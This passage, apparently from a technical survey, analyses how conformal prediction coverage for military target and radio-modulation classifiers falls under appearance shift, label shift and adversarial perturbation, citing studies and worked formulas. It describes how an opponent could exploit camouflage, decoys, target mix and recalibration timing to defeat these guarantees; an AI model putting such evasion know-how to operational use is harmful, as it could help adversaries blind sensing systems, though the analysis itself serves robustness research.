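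Barber and colleagues' bound is more useful when part of the calibration set is still current. Suppose the opponent repainted its vehicles partway through data collection, and 60 of the 99 calibration images show the new paint. Those 60 add nothing to the sum. Each of the other 39 adds at most 1 percentage point, so coverage falls by at most 39 points, however different the old paint looked.

If the repainting came after the last calibration image, all 99 terms may equal 1. The bound is then 99 points, more than the 90 points of coverage the system has to lose. An opponent creates this case by holding back a new method until the battle begins.

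Giving recent examples more weight does not solve the problem. Barber and colleagues study a weighted threshold in which each step back in time multiplies an example's weight by a factor ρ below 1. If k labelled examples have arrived since an abrupt change, the coverage gap is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this bound is 90 percentage points after 10 examples, 37 after 100 and 10 after 230. If no labelled examples have arrived since the change, as is usual for a deployed classifier, k is 0 and the bound is 100 points. Choosing ρ = 0.9 would discount old examples faster, but the weights of all past examples would then add up to less than 9, which is too little for a finite threshold at 90% coverage, so every prediction set would contain all four labels.

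Coverage may fall by much less than a bound of 100 points allows. Barber and colleagues simulated a regression problem with two abrupt changes, in which the method received the true value after each prediction and refitted its model. Coverage dropped steeply after each change but averaged 83.5% over the whole run without weights and 88.4% with ρ = 0.99. A receiver that gets no labels after an enemy changes its waveform cannot recover this way. Barber and colleagues note that if field data bear no resemblance to earlier data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

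Corrupt examples do much less damage in the calibration data than in the field. If the examples are independent and a share ε of the calibration data is corrupt while the field data are clean, Barber and colleagues prove that the miss rate is at most α/(1 − ε), where α is the target miss rate. With a 10% target and 10% of the calibration data corrupt, this limit is 11.1%. An opponent could raise the miss rate this way by planting very easy examples, which lower the threshold. If instead the calibration data are clean and 10% of the field inputs are corrupt, the system may miss all of the corrupt inputs and 10% of the rest, for a miss rate of 19%.

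### An opponent who can raise each score by a limited amount

Total variation distance ignores how far a score moves, but an opponent can often move it only a limited amount. A camouflage net, for example, might lower a tank's probability from 0.30 to 0.20 but no further. Let G be the most the opponent can raise the true label's score for a given input. G can vary between inputs and is never negative, because the opponent can always leave the input unchanged.

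In the worst case, the opponent raises each score S to S + G. The prediction set still contains the true label only if S + G ≤ q, so coverage falls from Pr(S ≤ q) to Pr(S + G ≤ q). The inputs lost are those that were at or below the threshold before and are above it now. Li's gap identity gives their share:

loss = Pr(q − G < S ≤ q)

The coverage loss is the probability that the clean score lies within G below the threshold. In the calibration column of the table above, 12% of true-label scores lie between 0.75 and 0.85. If the opponent can raise every score by 0.1, all of these cross the threshold, and coverage falls from 90% to 78%. A tank whose probability falls from 0.20 to 0.10 drops out of its prediction set, while one whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.50 stays in.

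The opponent can achieve this without knowing the threshold, because raising every score as far as possible is the best policy against any threshold. But the opponent does need to know which changes raise the score most. Real opponents can only guess, so they will usually do less damage than the identity allows.

If scores near the threshold have a density of at most L, and G is never larger than Ḡ, coverage falls by at most L × Ḡ. The 12% in the example lie in a band 0.1 wide, so the average density is 1.2. If the scores are spread evenly within the band, an opponent who can raise scores by 0.02 lowers coverage by 2.4 percentage points. If they are bunched just below the threshold, the same opponent could lower it by nearly 12 points.

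G is hard to find for a real classifier. If an input change of size ε is known to move the score by at most k × ε, then G is at most k × ε. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks with a known k to compute the highest and lowest scores that any attack of a given size could reach, and from these derives lower and upper limits on coverage under attack. For ordinary networks, the worst-case k tends to be too pessimistic. Aolaritei and colleagues found this in their tests and set k to 2 instead, which worked on their data but is not a proven limit. Limits of this kind suit small changes to pixels. A canvas cover changes so many pixels by so much that the resulting G would probably be too large to be informative.

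The designer must also count the scores near the threshold on labelled examples that played no part in setting it. Massena and colleagues do this to avoid an error, similar to overfitting, that they found in a coverage bound by Gendler and colleagues (2022). A 2024 paper had repeated the error. With 1,000 held-out examples, if 12% of the scores are near the threshold, that share has a standard error of about one percentage point.

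Opponents can combine small changes to everything with large changes to a few things. Aolaritei and colleagues derive the worst case when every score can rise by ε and a further share ρ of the inputs can get any score at all:

worst-case coverage = F_P(q − ε) − ρ

If new paint raises every score by up to 0.1 and 5% of the vehicles are under canvas covers that can defeat the classifier completely, coverage can fall to 78% − 5% = 73%. The formula reduces to the total variation bound when ε is zero and to the loss from raised scores when ρ is zero. Aolaritei and colleagues show that the formula is exact by constructing field distributions whose coverage comes arbitrarily close to the value it gives.

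The same analysis shows that to keep 90% coverage against this opponent, the designer must take the 95% quantile of the calibration scores instead of the 90% quantile, and then add 0.1 to it. If the opponent can disguise 10% or more of the vehicles, with no limit on their scores, no useful threshold exists, because all of those vehicles could be missed and the remaining ones would need complete coverage.

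### From zero coverage to more than nominal

These formulas allow coverage to fall to zero. Li notes that an attack reduces coverage to zero if it drives the true label's probability close to zero for every input. In the running example, a probability just below 0.15 is enough. The prediction sets can still look normal. If the classifier gives a disguised tank 0.90 for truck and 0.04 for tank, the set is {truck}, which an operator would normally read as a confident identification.

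Coverage can also rise. For scores without ties, Barber and colleagues' upper limit on coverage is the nominal level plus 1/(n+1) plus the same sum of distances that limits the loss. The size of a shift therefore does not determine whether coverage rises or falls. If an opponent runs out of camouflage nets, its vehicles become easier to recognise and coverage rises. In Hu and Su's experiment, messages that all gave the correct answer pushed about 4% of correct answers out of the prediction sets and brought about 7% in, so coverage rose above 90%.

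A large change in the data may not reduce coverage at all, as when new paint changes only the scores of wrong labels. If the colour never occurs in the calibration images, the total variation distance between the two sets of images is 1, yet coverage stays at 90%. Barber and colleagues give the mathematical example of a regression problem with inputs correlated over time. Swapping two data points noticeably changes the distribution of the data but hardly changes that of the prediction errors. They therefore state their main bound in terms of scores and treat the version based on raw data as a weaker consequence.

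### Why smaller prediction sets tend to lose more

When prediction sets are smaller, the true label's probability can fall less before the label is excluded. With a threshold of 0.85, the label "tank" drops out of the set when its probability falls below 0.15. With a threshold of 0.97, it stays in until its probability falls below 0.03, but more wrong labels stay in too. In the extreme case, the threshold is so high that every set contains all four labels, and a label drops out only if its score crosses that threshold.

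When Hu and Su raised nominal coverage from 90% to 95%, the coverage loss under unanimous wrong messages fell from 16.1 to 8.6 points. At 99%, the loss vanished because the sets contained nearly every answer. With APS scores, the sets held 4.0 of the 4 possible answers on average, so the apparent robustness had no practical value.

A set with a single label can also miss the true label when the ranking changes. If camouflage makes "truck" the most probable label and "tank" the second, a system that returns only the top label misses the tank, while one that returns the top two still covers it.

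The relation is only a tendency, because the loss of coverage depends on how many true-label scores are close enough to the threshold for the opponent to push them past it. Suppose a very accurate classifier gives 88% of true labels a score below 0.05, and its threshold is 0.60. Most of its sets contain one label, but only 2% of true-label scores lie between 0.05 and the threshold, so an opponent who can raise scores by 0.1 lowers coverage by at most 2 percentage points. An opponent who can reverse the classifier's top choice could eliminate nearly all of the same system's coverage. Designers who compare methods by average set size on exchangeable data will not see this difference, so they may pick the method with the most scores just below its threshold.

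## How far does coverage fall when targets and signals look different?

The formulas allow coverage to fall to zero or rise above the nominal level, so only measurements can show how a realistic change affects it. The closest match to military sensing here is a radio study. In *PhyCal*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at Southeast University in Nanjing tested classifiers that identify a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter varies a radio wave to carry data. They wrote about communications receivers, but a unit that intercepts an unknown transmission faces the same task, because it must know the modulation to decode the signal.

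### Radio signals in noise, at a distance and with echoes

The tests used three public datasets.

| Dataset | Signals | Calibration condition | Field condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RML22 | Simulated, 11 modulations | Signal 10 to 63 times as powerful as the noise (10 to 18 dB) | Noise 1 to 4 times as powerful as the signal (−6 to 0 dB) |
| MIGOU-MOD | Real transmissions, 11 modulations | Receiver 1 metre away | Receiver 6 metres away |
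| Multipath OTA | Real transmissions, 7 modulations | Direct path only | Direct path and two delayed echoes |

Zhang and colleagues also ran each test in the opposite direction, and ran controls in which calibration and field signals came from the same condition. They repeated every test 30 times, each time computing the threshold from 1,024 labelled signals and measuring coverage on 3,072 others. Their software scales all recordings to the same average power, so a weak signal reaches the classifier as a noisy one.

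The two sets of real transmissions have limits. Moving the receiver from 1 metre to 6 also changed the noise level and the distortion from the radio hardware, so the test does not isolate the effect of distance. In the third dataset, the echoes arrive 100 and 200 microseconds late. A natural echo would need a detour of at least 30 kilometres to be that late, but the link was indoors and only 3 metres long, so the echoes were presumably generated electronically.

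The team tried three network architectures, each in two versions. They trained one version only on signals from the calibration condition. They trained the other, called adapted, on those signals and then on 1,024 unlabelled signals from the field condition.

The LAC threshold set on clean signals for 90% coverage covered only 56.8% of noisy signals on the adapted version of ResNet-18, a common image-recognition architecture. The prediction sets therefore missed the true modulation about 43% of the time instead of 10%. Across all six networks, coverage was between 40% and 57%. Adaptation reduced the coverage error by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the architecture, when averaged over both directions.

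APS kept much higher coverage on the same network, at 82.4%. Its sets were also larger, averaging 1.88 labels over the four shifts in the first two datasets, compared with 1.38 for LAC. This fits the tendency for smaller sets to lose more coverage.

With the nominal level raised to 99%, LAC's coverage error between clean and noisy signals, averaged over both directions, was still 6.8 points on the best network and 19.6 on the worst. Almost all of that error is lost coverage, because coverage can exceed 99% by at most one point. On the adapted ResNet-18, the LAC sets for noisy signals held only 2.4 of the 11 labels on average, whereas the sets in Hu and Su's experiment held nearly every label.

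Coverage varied far more when the receiver moved. On the adapted ResNet-18, coverage at 6 metres was 85.8%, a loss that a designer might tolerate. Across the six networks, the error ranged from 4 to 37 points, and the worst network covered only about 53% of the signals. All six classified the same transmissions after the same change, so the coverage loss on one network is a poor predictor of the loss on another.

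Echoes reduced coverage even though the signals stayed at least 100 times as powerful as the noise. The LAC error on the adapted ResNet-18 averaged 12.8 points over both directions. A designer therefore can't tell from signal strength alone whether the threshold still works.

The controls rule out faulty code or a generally poor classifier as the cause. On the adapted ResNet-18, the four controls in the first two datasets had an average LAC error of about 1.2 points, close to the 0.9 expected by chance at this sample size. When Zhang and colleagues instead computed the threshold from 1,024 labelled noisy signals, coverage of noisy signals returned to 90.1%.

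Even that threshold covered some signals poorly. Coverage was 96.3% at 0 dB but 81.3% at −6 dB, so an opponent who sent only the weaker, −6 dB signals would hold coverage near 81% even if the designer had labelled field data. At 6 metres, a threshold set from labelled field signals covered only 58.3% of signals with 16-QAM, a modulation whose 16 signal states lie close together and are easy to confuse in noise.

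These tests involved no opponent, but one could similarly lower the signal-to-noise ratio by transmitting at lower power, moving its radios farther away or jamming the receiver with noise. Hills, buildings and repeaters can add echoes. The experiment degraded all modulations alike and kept their shares equal, except in a separate test with skewed shares, whereas a real opponent might reduce the power of only its most valuable emitters. The test from clean to noisy signals also assumes that the designer calibrated only in good conditions. If the designer had expected weak signals and included some in the calibration data, coverage would have fallen less.

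### Why reweighting the calibration data recovered so little

The usual remedy for covariate shift is to weight the calibration scores by the density ratio, Q(x)/P(x). In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas showed that this restores the nominal coverage if the change is purely covariate shift, every kind of field input can also occur in calibration, and the designer knows the true ratio.

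Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*, point out that in practice nobody knows the ratio, and designers estimate it by heuristics. Zhang and colleagues used a common heuristic, training a simple statistical model to tell calibration signals from field signals and turning its output into weights. A signal gets a weight of 3 if the model estimates that it is three times as likely to come from the field as from the calibration data. They kept all weights between 0.001 and 100.

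On the noisy signals, weighting raised coverage from 56.8% to 66.0%. That is little more than a quarter of the way back to 90%.

The effective sample size helps to explain why. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size is 1,024 if all 1,024 weights are equal. It drops to about 30 if 30 signals have a weight of 100 and the other 994 have a weight of 0.001, because the threshold then depends almost entirely on those 30. In the experiment, few calibration signals resembled those in the field, so the effective sample size fell from 1,024 to an average of 81 over the four shifts in the first two datasets, and to below 40 for the shift from clean to noisy signals.

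Zhang and colleagues attribute the low coverage to this collapse, but a small sample cannot be the whole explanation. With 40 independent calibration examples, true coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points and can land above or below the target. The measured average was 24 points too low. A more likely cause is that the heavily weighted signals were still far too clean. The noisiest calibration signals had a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB and the cleanest field signals 0 dB, a tenfold difference in noise relative to the signal. Weighting could favor the calibration signals most similar to the field signals, but their scores were still too low, which made the threshold too low. More calibration signals from the same clean range would have increased the effective sample size, but the threshold would still have been too low.

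Yilmaz and Heckel tested the same remedy, weighting, on pictures, with infographics as the field data. Weighting closed the coverage gap and beat the other methods when the calibration data contained all six styles of picture in the collection, including infographics. When the calibration data contained only photographs, weighting did slightly worse than a simpler method that adjusts the threshold by comparing the classifier's confidence on the calibration and field pictures.

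A tank under a truck-shaped canvas cover is an example of an appearance shift. Weighting by the density ratio is not generally enough to correct for this kind of shift, even when the calibration and test distributions overlap, according to *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*.

PhyCal, the team's own method, generates the missing calibration data. It adds simulated noise and fading at several strengths to the labelled signals, uses unlabelled field signals to estimate which mixture of these simulated signals matches the field, and computes the threshold from that mixture and the field signals. On the adapted ResNet-18, coverage of noisy signals rose to 89.8–89.9%, depending on the version, almost the same as with labelled field data. This is a form of matched calibration, and it depends on the field signals resembling some mixture of the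 simulated ones. Radio noise is easy to simulate because engineers have good models of it, but a designer has no such model of camouflage that the opponent has not yet shown.

### Blurred photographs, sketches and unfamiliar breeds

Researchers have measured the same effect on photographs for several years. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) calibrated on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and tested on copies altered in different ways, each at five strengths. The table gives LAC coverage at a nominal level of 90% for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B, a transformer that was more accurate on every test.

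| Alteration | ResNet-50, weakest | ResNet-50, strongest | ViT-B, weakest | ViT-B, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 87.1% | 75.6% | 87.7% | 82.2% |
| Motion blur | 80.9% | 24.5% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| Random noise | 77.9% | 11.5% | 84.8% | 52.3% |
| Contrast | 80.8% | 7.3% | 85.3% | 28.0% |

Even the weakest alterations reduced coverage, by 2 to 12 points. At full strength, the loss depended heavily on the kind of change. Coverage for ViT-B fell by 8 points when images were brightened and by 62 when their contrast was changed. Changing the contrast leaves an object's outline in place, so designers can't assume a change is harmless just because people would still recognise the object.

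The size of the prediction sets often gave no sign of the lost coverage. Averaged over the five strengths of noise, ViT-B's coverage fell to 72.8%, while its average set shrank from 1.19 labels to 1.16, so an operator would still have seen mostly single labels. APS kept coverage at 91.2% on the same images, but its average set grew from 4.6 labels to 34. On the images with altered contrast, DeiT-B, another transformer, reached 98.4% coverage with APS, but with 216 labels per set. An operator could hardly use a list that long, although its length would at least be a sign that something is wrong.

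Changes of style reduce coverage more than mild blur does. Yilmaz and Heckel calibrated on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches of the same kinds of object. At a nominal coverage of 90%, APS covered 64% of the sketches, while LAC and RAPS, a variant of APS that penalises large sets, each covered 38%.

Another of their tests is closer to a military problem. They trained and calibrated a classifier on some breeds of each animal and tested it on others. For example, the calibration images labeled "domestic cat" showed tiger cats and Egyptian cats, while the test images showed Persian and Siamese cats. APS coverage fell from 90% to 68%. An army that fields a new variant of a known tank makes a similar change, because the label still applies but the details the classifier learned no longer match. How far coverage fell would depend on how different the variant looked.

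Kasa and Taylor also used ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, although people could recognise the objects. LAC's coverage on these images was 2.9% with ResNet-50. Coverage fell less with networks that had not been used to select the images, to 17.6% with the larger ResNet-152 and 48.6% with ViT-B. An opponent with a similar classifier could look for conditions in which it fails, without altering any images, and could expect part of the loss of coverage to carry over to the real system.

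Labelled field data can restore coverage, but the resulting prediction sets may carry little useful information. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* applies both a change of appearance and random noise to three small image collections, with nominal coverage of 80%. Under the strongest changes, coverage fell to 24% for handwritten digits, 30% for photographs in 10 classes and 56% for photographs in 100 classes. Calibrating on labelled examples of the changed images brought all three back to about 80%, but the sets then contained an average of 5.5 of the 10 possible labels for digits and 5.1 of 10 for the 10-class photographs.

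Newer networks lose less coverage. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images before being adapted to a task. They fitted a final classification layer to each model, calibrated on ImageNet and tested on sketches, artwork, the misclassified photographs of ImageNet-A and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. APS coverage stayed at or near the nominal level on every test, while LAC and RAPS coverage was clearly lower on several.

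The difference from the 64% coverage that Yilmaz and Heckel measured for APS on sketches may come from the networks, since theirs were convolutional. Fillioux and colleagues found that transformers lost less coverage than convolutional networks, and Kasa and Taylor found that more accurate networks generally had higher coverage when the data changed. The most accurate networks of 2026 would therefore probably lose less coverage on these images than the older ones did. Using them would still involve a trade-off, because APS kept its coverage by returning more labels, and the average set grew most on the hardest images.

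APS and RAPS also differed in their coverage of individual classes. When CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, was tested on ImageNet-A, APS coverage was fairly close to the nominal level for most classes. RAPS coverage was spread almost evenly from low to high across classes, so many classes had far too little.

These experiments all used civilian pictures, and none used camouflaged vehicles, infrared, radar or aerial images. Blur, noise and low contrast are reasonable stand-ins for haze, smoke and long range, but weaker ones for camouflage, which is designed to remove the features that observers rely on. A camouflage net might reduce coverage more or less than strong blur does, depending on how well it hides those features.

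### One shock, eight tasks

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examines the effect of one historical shock, the COVID-19 pandemic, on several prediction tasks. It used a company's supply-chain records to predict eight properties of orders, such as the payment terms and the office that would handle the sale. The classifiers were sets of decision trees trained on records from before February 2020. The APS thresholds were set using data from February to July 2020, and the test data came from later months. The study therefore measures the effect of the change from the first months of the pandemic to the later period, using classifiers trained on data from neither period.

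With nominal coverage of 90%, actual coverage of the later records ranged from 12.4% to 99.9%. Coverage did not fall for predictions of the sales office. It was between 73% and 87% for four other tasks, but fell to 22% for shipping conditions, 14% for payment terms and 12% for the sales group. Each calibration set held at least 35,000 records, so sampling error in the threshold does not explain these drops.

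Lee attributes the difference mainly to how heavily a classifier depends on one feature. In the three tasks that collapsed, a single feature carried 47% to 54% of the total importance, a measure of how much each feature moves the predictions. For shipping conditions and the sales group, that feature was the sales document number, and the training and test records shared only 2% of these numbers. Document numbers change over time even without a pandemic, but the passing of time alone does not explain the collapse, since a comparison using only records from 2018 and 2019 gave losses 6 to 143 times smaller.

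Dependence on one feature did not always lead to failure. The sales organisation also accounted for 43% of the feature importance in the sales-office classifier, but its values stayed much the same. The amount of change in the data was an even weaker predictor of coverage loss. Three standard tests for distribution shift detected a shift on all eight tasks, and their readings had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage.

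In the tasks where coverage collapsed, the prediction sets also became smaller, because the classifiers grew more confident in wrong answers. Coverage also varied with the random seed used in training. Lee trained 50 classifiers for each task with the same settings and different seeds, and the published confidence intervals imply that coverage for the sales group had a standard deviation of about 33 points. A deployed system would be just one such classifier, so its coverage could be much higher or lower than the average.

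An army might find the same pattern among its own classifiers. If one recognises a radar mainly by its carrier frequency and another by a combination of frequency, pulse length and scan pattern, a change of frequency could ruin the first and barely affect the second. Lee's measure of dependence may not identify the vulnerable system in advance, though. It tracked the loss well for the main type of decision-tree model, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over the eight tasks. The correlation was only 0.43 for neural networks, which most image and signal classifiers use.

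## How far does coverage fall when the mix of targets changes?

An opponent can lower coverage without changing how any target looks, by sending more of the types that the system covers poorly. This change is called label shift. Its effect is easier to predict than that of camouflage, because a designer who knows the coverage of each class can work out the worst case before the system enters service.

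### A weighted average with a floor

Let c(y) be the coverage within class y and q(y) that class's share of the field data. Average coverage is then

field coverage = Σ q(y) · c(y)

Pure label shift changes the share of each class but not the distribution of inputs within it. Each class's scores therefore keep the same distribution, and a fixed threshold still covers the same fraction c(y) of class y.

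| Class | Coverage within the class | Share in calibration | Share in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 98% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Carrier | 95% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Tank | 77% | 33.3% | 80% |
| **Average coverage** | | **90%** | **80.9%** |

Coverage in the field is 0.1 × 98 + 0.1 × 95 + 0.8 × 77 = 80.9%. Coverage falls by 9.1 points even though no vehicle has become harder to recognise.

Since the shares are nonnegative and sum to one, the average cannot be lower than the smallest c(y). In the example this floor is 77%, which the opponent reaches by sending only tanks, so pure label shift can lower coverage by at most 13 points. The general bound from total variation distance is much looser. The distance between the two sets of shares is 0.467, so that bound would allow coverage to fall to 43.3%. Multiplying the distance by the 21-point difference between the best and worst class coverage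 gives a tighter limit of 9.8 points on the drop.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, point out that coverage should fall little if the classes are almost perfectly separable, however their shares change. It can fall further when some classes are much harder to classify than others.

### Why the worst-covered class is often a rare one

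In the example, the prediction set has a 23% chance of omitting the correct label for a tank and a 2% chance for a truck, so an opponent who could use either would do better to send tanks. Vehicle types are rarely interchangeable, but the mix can shift towards tanks even if the opponent knows nothing about the classifier. For example, an armoured assault would raise the share of tanks if the calibration images showed months of routine supply traffic.

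The 90% guarantee gives a rare class little protection. If class y makes up a share p(y) of the calibration distribution, its misses add p(y) × (1 − c(y)) to the overall miss rate. That contribution cannot exceed the total miss rate α, so

c(y) ≥ 1 − α/p(y)

Coverage must be at least 70% for a class that makes up a third of the data, and at least 50% for one that makes up a fifth. For a class that makes up a tenth or less, the minimum is zero. Missile launchers, air-defence radars and command vehicles are few in any army, so they will often be in this last group.

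The inequality allows coverage of a rare class to be low, and rarity also tends to make it low. A rare class usually has fewer training images, and even a perfect classifier gives it a lower probability when an image is ambiguous. In the earlier example, where one in five trucks and tanks appeared as a blurred shape, that shape had a 25% probability of being a tank. If tanks make up only 3% of the calibration data instead of 10%, the probability falls to 3/33, or 9%. A threshold of 0.85 requires at least 15%, so the system misses every blurred tank.

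### Measured losses

Podkopaev and Ramdas showed that a change of mix breaks coverage even for a perfect classifier. They simulated three overlapping classes and gave the classifier the exact probabilities for the calibration mix. When they changed the class shares from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the uncorrected prediction sets did not achieve the nominal coverage over 1,000 repetitions. The same happened with a small neural network that sorted white wines into three quality grades, when the lowest grade rose from 10% to 40% of the wines and the highest fell from 50% to 10%.

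Randomly changing the mix of targets often does little harm to coverage. Wang and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 26 families of three classes each and drew 100 random mixes, most of them dominated by a few families. At a nominal level of 90%, LAC on a vision transformer averaged 90.5% coverage, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points across mixes. When the mixes were more even, the standard deviation fell to 1.1 points.

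The way the team drew the mixes implies that coverage of the individual families had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If those values are roughly normally distributed, the worst of the 26 families had coverage near 80%, and an opponent who sent only that family instead of a random mix would lower coverage by about 10 points. The team also tried setting the threshold for the hardest family. This kept coverage well above the nominal level in every mix, so the prediction sets were unnecessarily large in most of them.

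In the radio study by Zhang and colleagues, a LAC threshold set using labelled field signals restored average coverage on the adapted ResNet-18 when all modulations were equally common. But coverage for the worst modulation was only 69.8%, averaged over the four shifts in noise and distance, compared with 51.7% under the original threshold. Overall coverage could fall to these levels if every signal used the worst modulation.

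In a further test, they skewed the traffic so that three simple modulations made up 70% of the signals in the two datasets with 11 modulations, and 75% in the third dataset. With a threshold set from labelled field signals, coverage of the worst class was 64.2% for the adapted ResNet-18 and 40.0% for CSPMNet, a smaller network trained only on the calibration condition. On the real transmissions recorded at 1 and 6 metres, CSPMNet's coverage of the worst class was 4.9%.

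Those labelled signals came from the field traffic and presumably had the same skew, so average coverage should have stayed near 90%. The simple modulations have low scores, so they lower the threshold when they dominate the calibration data. The other eight modulations make up 30% of the traffic, or less than 4% each if they are equally common, so the system can miss one of them almost completely and still reach 90% average coverage.

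Fresh labelled data can thus make a system more vulnerable to the next change. An opponent could transmit simple signals while the designer recalibrates, then switch to the modulation with 4.9% coverage. In the same test, PhyCal kept its original balanced set of labelled signals, and its coverage of the worst class on CSPMNet was about 81%. This version of PhyCal also adjusts the score for the quality of each signal, so the balanced data may not be the only reason for the higher coverage.

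### Correcting the threshold for a new mix

A designer who knows the new shares can restore average coverage by weighting the calibration scores. Podkopaev and Ramdas give each calibration example the weight q(y)/p(y), which is its class's share in the field divided by that class's share in the calibration set. In the table above, each tank would get a weight of 2.4 and each truck or carrier 0.3. The threshold then rises towards the tanks' scores.

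The new shares can be estimated from unlabelled field data. For example, a two-class system might give "truck" as its top label for 90% of trucks and 20% of tanks in calibration, and for 34% of all images in the field. If t is the share of trucks in the field, then 0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.34, which gives 20% trucks and 80% tanks. With more classes, the method solves one equation per class. In the wine test, weights from estimated shares gave slightly worse coverage than weights from the true shares, but much better coverage than no correction.

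The calculation assumes that the appearance of tanks has not changed. Suppose the opponent makes some tanks harder to recognise by covering them with canvas, so that the top label is "truck" for 55% of tanks instead of 20%. If 80% of the targets in the field are tanks, the classifier now outputs "truck" for 62% of images, and the equation gives a tank share of only 40%. The designer would then give tanks half the weight they need.

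### A separate threshold for each class

Class-wise calibration does not require estimating the mix. The designer groups the calibration examples by true label and computes a separate threshold for each class from that class's scores. The prediction set for a field image includes "tank" if the tank score is at or below the tank threshold, and the same rule applies to every other class.

This still works under pure label shift because the ranking proof applies within each class. A field tank is exchangeable with the calibration tanks, so its set contains "tank" with probability at least 90%, however many trucks are on the road. If every c(y) is at least 90%, so is any weighted average of them. The method is a form of Mondrian conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage separately for groups that do not overlap. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) traces the name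 to the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases consist of separate rectangles.

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires more calibration data. If the 1,024 labelled signals in the radio study were split evenly among 11 modulations, each threshold would be based on about 93 signals. The standard deviation of true coverage would be 3.1 percentage points for each class, compared with 0.9 for a common threshold. At a nominal level of 99%, 93 signals are too few for a finite threshold, so every prediction set would contain every label.

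Prediction sets can also grow. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with about 350 calibration examples, class-wise thresholds gave larger sets than a common threshold when the mix stayed the same. After the mix changed, the class-wise sets were about the same size as those from the weighted threshold. With only about 100 examples, the class-wise sets were again larger. The rarest class made up 10% of the calibration data, so it had about 10 examples, just above the nine needed for a finite threshold. In about a third of random draws of 100, it would have fewer than nine, and every set would include its label. Even when coverage holds, an opponent can make the average set larger by sending the types that are easiest to confuse.

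The guarantee for a class holds only on average over that class. Say that 80% of the calibration tanks are an old model with 95% coverage and 20% are a newer one with 70%. Coverage of tanks is 90%, but an opponent who sends only the newer model lowers it to 70%. Bairaktari and colleagues found a similar problem in a test on toxic online comments, with groups defined by the label and by the people a comment mentioned. With an average of 250 calibration examples per group, class-wise calibration had the smallest coverage error of the methods compared, but more data did not reduce that error because the groups within each class differed. Their method, which adjusts the threshold for overlapping groups, did better once there were more than 500 examples per group. It needs a list of the groups in advance, and its error bound for a group is inversely proportional to the group's share of the data.

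Class-wise calibration also fails when appearance changes, because the tank threshold was set using tanks as they used to look. A change in the mix can then lower average coverage further. Suppose coverage is 90% in every class and 10% of targets are tanks. If new camouflage nets reduce tank coverage to 60%, average coverage falls to 87%. If the opponent also raises the share of tanks to 80%, average coverage falls to 66%, although the change in mix alone would have left it at 90%.

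### Targets that have no label

Vehicles of an unlisted type have zero coverage at any threshold, so average coverage can fall as far as zero once they appear. If motorcycles make up 20% of the vehicles that the four-label classifier meets and coverage of the rest is 90%, average coverage is 0.8 × 90% = 72%. Raising the nominal level to 99% brings it only to 79%, and even sets with all four labels would reach no more than 80%.

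This failure is hard to detect from the prediction sets. A LAC threshold of 0.85 includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. With four labels, the highest probability is always at least 25%, so no set is empty and every motorcycle gets one or more labels, all of them wrong.

Weighting does not help either, because Podkopaev and Ramdas require every class in the field to occur in the calibration distribution. Otherwise q(y)/p(y) divides by zero. Estimating the shares from unlabelled images would count the motorcycles as whatever they most resemble, perhaps cars, which would distort the weights of the listed classes too.

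If a listed type has no calibration examples, a common threshold can still include its label in the set, but nothing guarantees how often. Class-wise calibration includes the label in every set, which guarantees coverage for that type, but the label's presence then carries no information. If the list names individual tank models, a new model has no correct label. Broader labels leave fewer targets unlisted but tell the operator less about each one.

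Coverage depends on how evaluators count decoys. If a force sets out 25 decoys among 100 real vehicles and the system covers 90 of the real ones, coverage is 90% when evaluators leave out the decoys and 72% when they count each decoy as a miss. Adding "decoy" to the list of labels lets the system cover decoys, but the designer then needs examples of the ones the opponent will use.

Research on target recognition treats the appearance of unlisted types as the open-set problem. According to *Exploring Reinforced Class Separability and Discriminative Representations* (2024), current algorithms for synthetic aperture radar mostly assume that training included every class that will appear. Chakravarthy and colleagues write that deep classifiers "lack robustness in open set problems", and they calibrated confidences for both open-set and closed-set tasks.

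The usual remedy is a detector that flags inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, Warner and Patel (2024) tested two detectors on the task of telling ships from background clutter in satellite images. Their detectors identified unknown images better than OpenMax, an established method, and they suggest that an operator could use the detector's output to decide whether to believe the classifier. A detector can replace a wrong prediction set with a warning, but it cannot supply the missing label. It is also likely to work better on a motorcycle than on a good decoy, because the opponent has built the decoy to resemble a listed target.

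## How far does coverage fall when inputs are deliberately perturbed?

The noise, blur and echoes in the earlier experiments affected every input regardless of how the classifier would react. An adversarial perturbation is computed to make the classifier err, so a much smaller one can do as much damage. Researchers have measured its effect on coverage almost entirely by altering the image files of civilian photographs.

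### Perturbation budgets

If x is the input and δ the change, the classifier receives x + δ. Researchers limit the size of δ with a budget ε, which they measure in one of two ways:

- **ℓ∞ limit:** no single value in the input changes by more than ε.
- **ℓ₂ limit:** the square root of the sum of all squared changes is at most ε, so a large change in one place leaves less for the others.

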